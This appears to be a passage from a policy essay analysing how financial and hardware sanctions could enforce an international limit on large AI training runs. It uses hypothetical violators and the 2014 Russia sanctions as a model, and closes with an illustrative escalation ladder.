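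A much larger violation would give the enforcers more time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the most advanced training runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by about 2029. At that rate, such runs would take four or five months in 2026. This is long enough to detect a run and argue about it, but short compared with the life of a typical bond.

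A lending ban would be a poor way to stop one illegal training run, but it might slow the development of the next model, because developers need money more before a run than during it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that developers use most of their research computing for running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models they never release. A developer short of money would have to cut that work.

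However, a penalty can deter an offense even if it comes afterwards. Drivers slow down to avoid fines that arrive by post weeks later. Suppose a ban would force Halden to replace its $8 billion with loans costing 3 percentage points more, or $240 million a year. If Halden expects the illegal model to earn it an extra $150 million a year, it is better off complying. The threat deters Halden only if it thinks the ban will come and its government won't pay the difference.

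Investors may also react long before any debt falls due. CoreWeave's bonds dropped again in November after candidates who wanted to slow data-center construction won several elections for governor, including in Texas. This fits Singh's view that the threat of restrictions can do damage by itself, though the drop would hurt CoreWeave only when it next needed to borrow.

### Whether the violator's government would pay

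A determined government could afford to shield its AI companies, as Russia shielded its banks. Neoclouds owe roughly $75 billion in total, since the $49 billion they must repay between 2030 and 2032 is about 65 percent of their debt. China could take on that much debt for less than half a percent of one year's output. Ahn and Ludema's model predicts that governments will protect the firms whose products they most need, and many governments would rank an AI developer high among those firms.

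But Halden's government might not want to help. The sanctions punished Russian banks for what the Russian army had done, so the Kremlin had an obvious reason to support them. Halden broke the rules itself, possibly without telling anyone, and embarrassed a government that had signed the agreement. The parties could discourage a rescue by agreeing in advance that subsidizing a restricted developer is a separate violation.

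This would be hard to enforce for Qinghe. A state bank can renew a company's loan on generous terms, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the bank meant to shield the company or keep a good customer. Keerati and Nigmatulina still disagree about the motives of Russian banks, even with years of accounts to study. The question doesn't arise for the ministry, because the government was paying from the start.

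### Threats and promises the violator has to believe

A violator has reasons, from the record since 2014, to doubt that the next step will come. The West stopped adding sanctions after Minsk II, and Trump waived the newest ones in October 2026. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, China or the United States could also block a finding against itself.

Barnett (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Closing Window* that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to punish others. That is plausible for a secret attempt to build superintelligence, but much less so for a chip register that is 40 days late, when nobody is frightened and a punishment would cost the enforcers money.

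The parties could make small penalties more credible by agreeing that each penalty would begin on a fixed day unless they voted to stop it. No leader would then have to take the political risk of proposing one. Each government would still have to enforce the penalty at home, and a president could refuse to do so.

Promises of relief might be more believable than in 2014, because Halden can file a register or admit inspectors on its own, much as Rusal could change its board, whereas Sberbank could do nothing about the Donbas. A finished model is a harder case because the violator cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. If the enforcers demand such proof, they will never grant relief, and the violator will have no reason to cooperate.

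Those imposing the sanctions would have to ask for things they can check, such as surrendered chips and a year of clean inspections. The violator might then keep some of what it gained. The United States also restricted Qinghe's access to chips and investors when there was no agreement to break, so Qinghe might expect the same restrictions to continue under another name.

### Losses on the enforcers' side

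Cutting off a company like Halden would be a manageable risk, but cutting off a much larger developer would be riskier, because the biggest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-center developers and related businesses, according to Lichtenberg. Life insurers and funds that buy high-yield bonds hold some of the riskier debt.

Exempting old debt, as OFAC did in 2014, would not fully protect these lenders, because a developer that can't refinance may be unable to repay them. Many would then be left with chips as security, and chips lose value quickly. Feeley cites an index in which the price of renting an H100 fell by about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025.

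The enforcers would also know less about who might be hurt by a lending ban. In 2014, Treasury economists could study Russia's foreign debts in detail. Seven large technology companies now have more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt, and Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides." The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A ban on lending to one developer could easily hurt its suppliers, landlords and customers.

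Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, yet the Bank of England saw no significant effect on broader markets, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because those were mostly losses on shares. A lending ban could cause defaults on debt, which do more harm to banks.

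The table applies the six premises to the three violators, assuming the enforcers restrict only new financing.

| Premise | Halden | Qinghe | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs the enforcers' money | Yes | Hardly | No |
| The shortage comes in time | Too late to stop the run, but it could slow later models | No | No |
| Its government won't pay | Possibly | Unlikely | False, since it already pays |
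| It believes the next step will come | Yes, if the steps are automatic | Doubtful | Doubtful, and the step would cost it little |
| It believes in relief | Yes, if the terms are within its control | Doubtful | Irrelevant without pressure |
| The enforcers can bear the cost | Yes | Yes, unless China retaliates | Yes, unless the state retaliates |

Halden is the only one of the three that a lending ban could plausibly deter. Like VTB, it needs Western money, and like Rusal, it can meet the terms for release from sanctions.

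### When the violator is American

American companies do most of the borrowing described above, and other governments cannot cut off their access to dollars. OFAC could, but an American president seems very unlikely to list a leading American developer because China complained.

European governments control access to some of the money. According to Moltzen, four companies involved in the buildout raised €15 billion and another $50 billion in the week from 29 October to 5 November 2026. If Europe had closed its market, they could have tried to sell more bonds in dollars. Russia was in the opposite position in 2014, because the governments enforcing the sanctions controlled all the largest capital markets.

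Other countries have more control over hardware, since an American developer needs chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But the Taiwanese and Dutch governments rely on the United States for their security, so they would be reluctant to cut off American companies. China could restrict exports of rare earth minerals, but this would be too broad a response to one training run, because it would hurt carmakers and many other American manufacturers as well as the developer.

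The American government is therefore the most practical enforcer against an American company. The agreement could require each party to pass a law that punishes training above the limit, and treat a failure to apply that law as a violation by the party itself. Washington would then be acting under its own law, which is politically easier than acting at a rival's request.

If the American government is the violator, few responses fall between a protest and a confrontation. Baker and colleagues list several responses to a serious breach, including breaking the same rule in return, export controls, an end to sharing the benefits of AI, and cyber or physical attacks.

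China would see this imbalance before signing. A system of financial penalties that worked on Europe's companies and a few of China's, but not on America's, would look like an American weapon. An agreement is more likely to last if it depends on supplies that both sides need and neither can provide alone.

### New chips as the counterpart of new debt

Computing hardware is a better target for restrictions than money. A ban on new chips would copy the central feature of the 2014 directives by stopping new supplies and leaving the existing stock alone. Halden would keep the chips it had installed, just as Sberbank kept the money it had borrowed before September 2014. No one would seize property, and the enforcers could begin to lift the ban by approving the next delivery.

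Such a ban would be fairly easy to monitor, because Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Its effects would also build up faster than those of a lending ban. A developer that planned to double its chips every six months, the rate in Gan's model, would have half as many as planned six months into the ban and a quarter as many after a year.

The comparison with debt fails in three ways.

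- A borrower has to repay its old debt, but a developer doesn't have to return its old chips. A lending ban gradually drains a company's existing funds, while a chip ban only stops its stock from growing.
- Old chips become more useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, chips installed today could do in two years what nine times as many can do now.
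- The violator may already have enough. Halden trained its model on chips it owned, so a ban on further deliveries would not have stopped the run.

A chip ban would also do little within Gan's longest response window, four months. By the end of it, a violator would have 37 percent fewer chips than planned. In his model, research speed falls much less than chip supply, so research would be about a fifth slower by then and only about a tenth slower on average over the four months. That might matter in a close race, but it would not be enough for an enforcer that discovered the violation late.

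Other supplies work at different speeds:

| What the enforcers cut off | When it starts to hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Over several months | The violator may own enough already |
| Spare parts | As equipment fails | The violator can stockpile parts or take them from other machines |
| Chipmaking tools | Probably over years | It affects only countries that make chips |
| Rented computing | Within hours | It has no effect on a violator that uses its own chips |

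Cutting off spare parts would reduce the number of installed chips, but probably slowly. If 5 percent of Halden's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 9,500 of its 10,000 after a year. Cutting off chipmaking tools would work even more slowly, though it would give the enforcers some leverage over Qinghe and the ministry if China cannot make equally good machines.

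Rented computing is the closest match for a short-term loan, because the customer needs the supplier's cooperation every day. If Halden rented its 10,000 chips, the cloud provider could stop the run on its second day. Barnett recommends steering small buyers toward rented computing instead of selling them chips, mainly because chips in a few large data centers are easier to track. The policy would also let enforcers cut off more developers' computing.

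Licenses could give the enforcers similar power over chips that a developer owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing built into the hardware among its proposed controls. For example, a chip might work for 30 days and then need a new code. The license would be a little like a 30-day loan, which the enforcers could renew or let lapse.

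However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists enforcement through chips among the tools that do not yet meet the standard an international agreement would need. Governments might also refuse to let their data centers depend on a rival's approval to run. For now, enforcers can quickly stop only the computing that a violator rents, or chips that inspectors can already access.

### An illustrative ladder of responses

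The following ladder is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues but replaces their two-member Council with a panel that excludes the accused party. Penalties start automatically unless the panel votes to stop them. A run can be suspended only if the panel confirms within 12 hours that the evidence is credible.

| Step and trigger | Measure | What ends it | Time limit |
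|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A party updates its chip register more than 14 days late | Public notice, and no new chips for the organizations whose entries are missing | A complete register | If it is still incomplete after 45 days, step 2 applies |
| 2. Inspectors find an undeclared group of more than 16 but no more than 500 H100s | No new chips for the owner | The owner registers the chips and moves them to a monitored data center | 90 days, then step 3 |
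| 3. A party refuses an inspection for 72 hours | The site's operator also loses rented computing and new loans of more than 30 days | Inspectors enter and account for the chips and electricity used | 30 days, then the panel decides whether to apply step 4 |
| 4. There is credible evidence of an unapproved run, or of more than 500 undeclared H100s | The operator switches off the chips within 12 hours and admits inspectors. Rented computing stops the same day | The records show there was no unapproved run, or the operator ends it and hands over the records | 72 hours, which the panel can extend by 30 days at a time |
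| 5. A developer completes a run above 10²⁴ FLOP | All the restrictions above, and the developer gives up the chips it used | The developer deletes the model in front of inspectors and passes 12 months of inspections | The loan limit ends after 6 clean months and the rest after 12. Only a vote can extend the restrictions beyond 24 months |

A violator starts at the step that matches its breach, so a developer caught during an illegal run goes straight to step 4. If its government pays the developer's costs or blocks the inspectors, the ban on new chips and chipmaking tools covers the whole country.

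Suppose Halden starts its illegal run on a Monday morning in a monitored data center, and inspectors notice it that evening. The panel confirms the evidence overnight, and the chips are off by Tuesday evening. Halden has trained without approval, but it has used at most about 0.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the limit.

The ladder borrows from the 2014 sanctions and tries to correct two of their faults. The violator can meet most of the ladder's conditions alone, whereas Russia could not fully implement the Minsk agreements alone, and relief after a completed run comes in two parts. Loan limits appear only in steps where the enforcers have time to wait for them to work.

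The 2014 design would be much weaker against the ministry, which could ignore an order to switch off chips on a military base. The enforcers could still cut off new chips and tools for the whole country, but this would not stop the run. They would then have to choose between accepting the model and using force.

### When one breach may be irreversible

Critics could object that responding in steps is dangerous when one violation might do permanent harm. Barnett warns that nobody can reliably recognize a point of no return before reaching it. A dangerous model might take 10,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. By the time the enforcers imposed their harshest penalties, they might be punishing a government for something they could no longer contain.

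The objection holds for any plan that starts with a mild response to every breach. This ladder instead puts the response to a suspected run near the top, before anyone knows what the model can do. It also relies on the safety margin that Scher and colleagues built into their limit.

That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement begins, ten times the limit. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, the margin disappears in about two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, the margin lasts less than seven months. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose. Otherwise, graduated responses that were safe at first would become too risky.

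Treating every breach as a potential catastrophe has its own dangers. If 24 unregistered chips bring the same punishment as an illegal training run, a university that finds them in a storeroom has a reason to keep quiet. A developer already in breach also has less reason to stop. And few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data center because a form was filed late.

The risk of irreversible harm justifies a fast first response more than a severe one. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, switching off 10,000 of them for three days costs about $1.4 million, less than half a percent of their purchase price. The enforcers could compensate the owner after a false alarm and still be willing to act on the next alarm. These steps may not deter a government that thinks one secret model would bring it lasting dominance, and stopping it would depend on finding its chips before the training run began.
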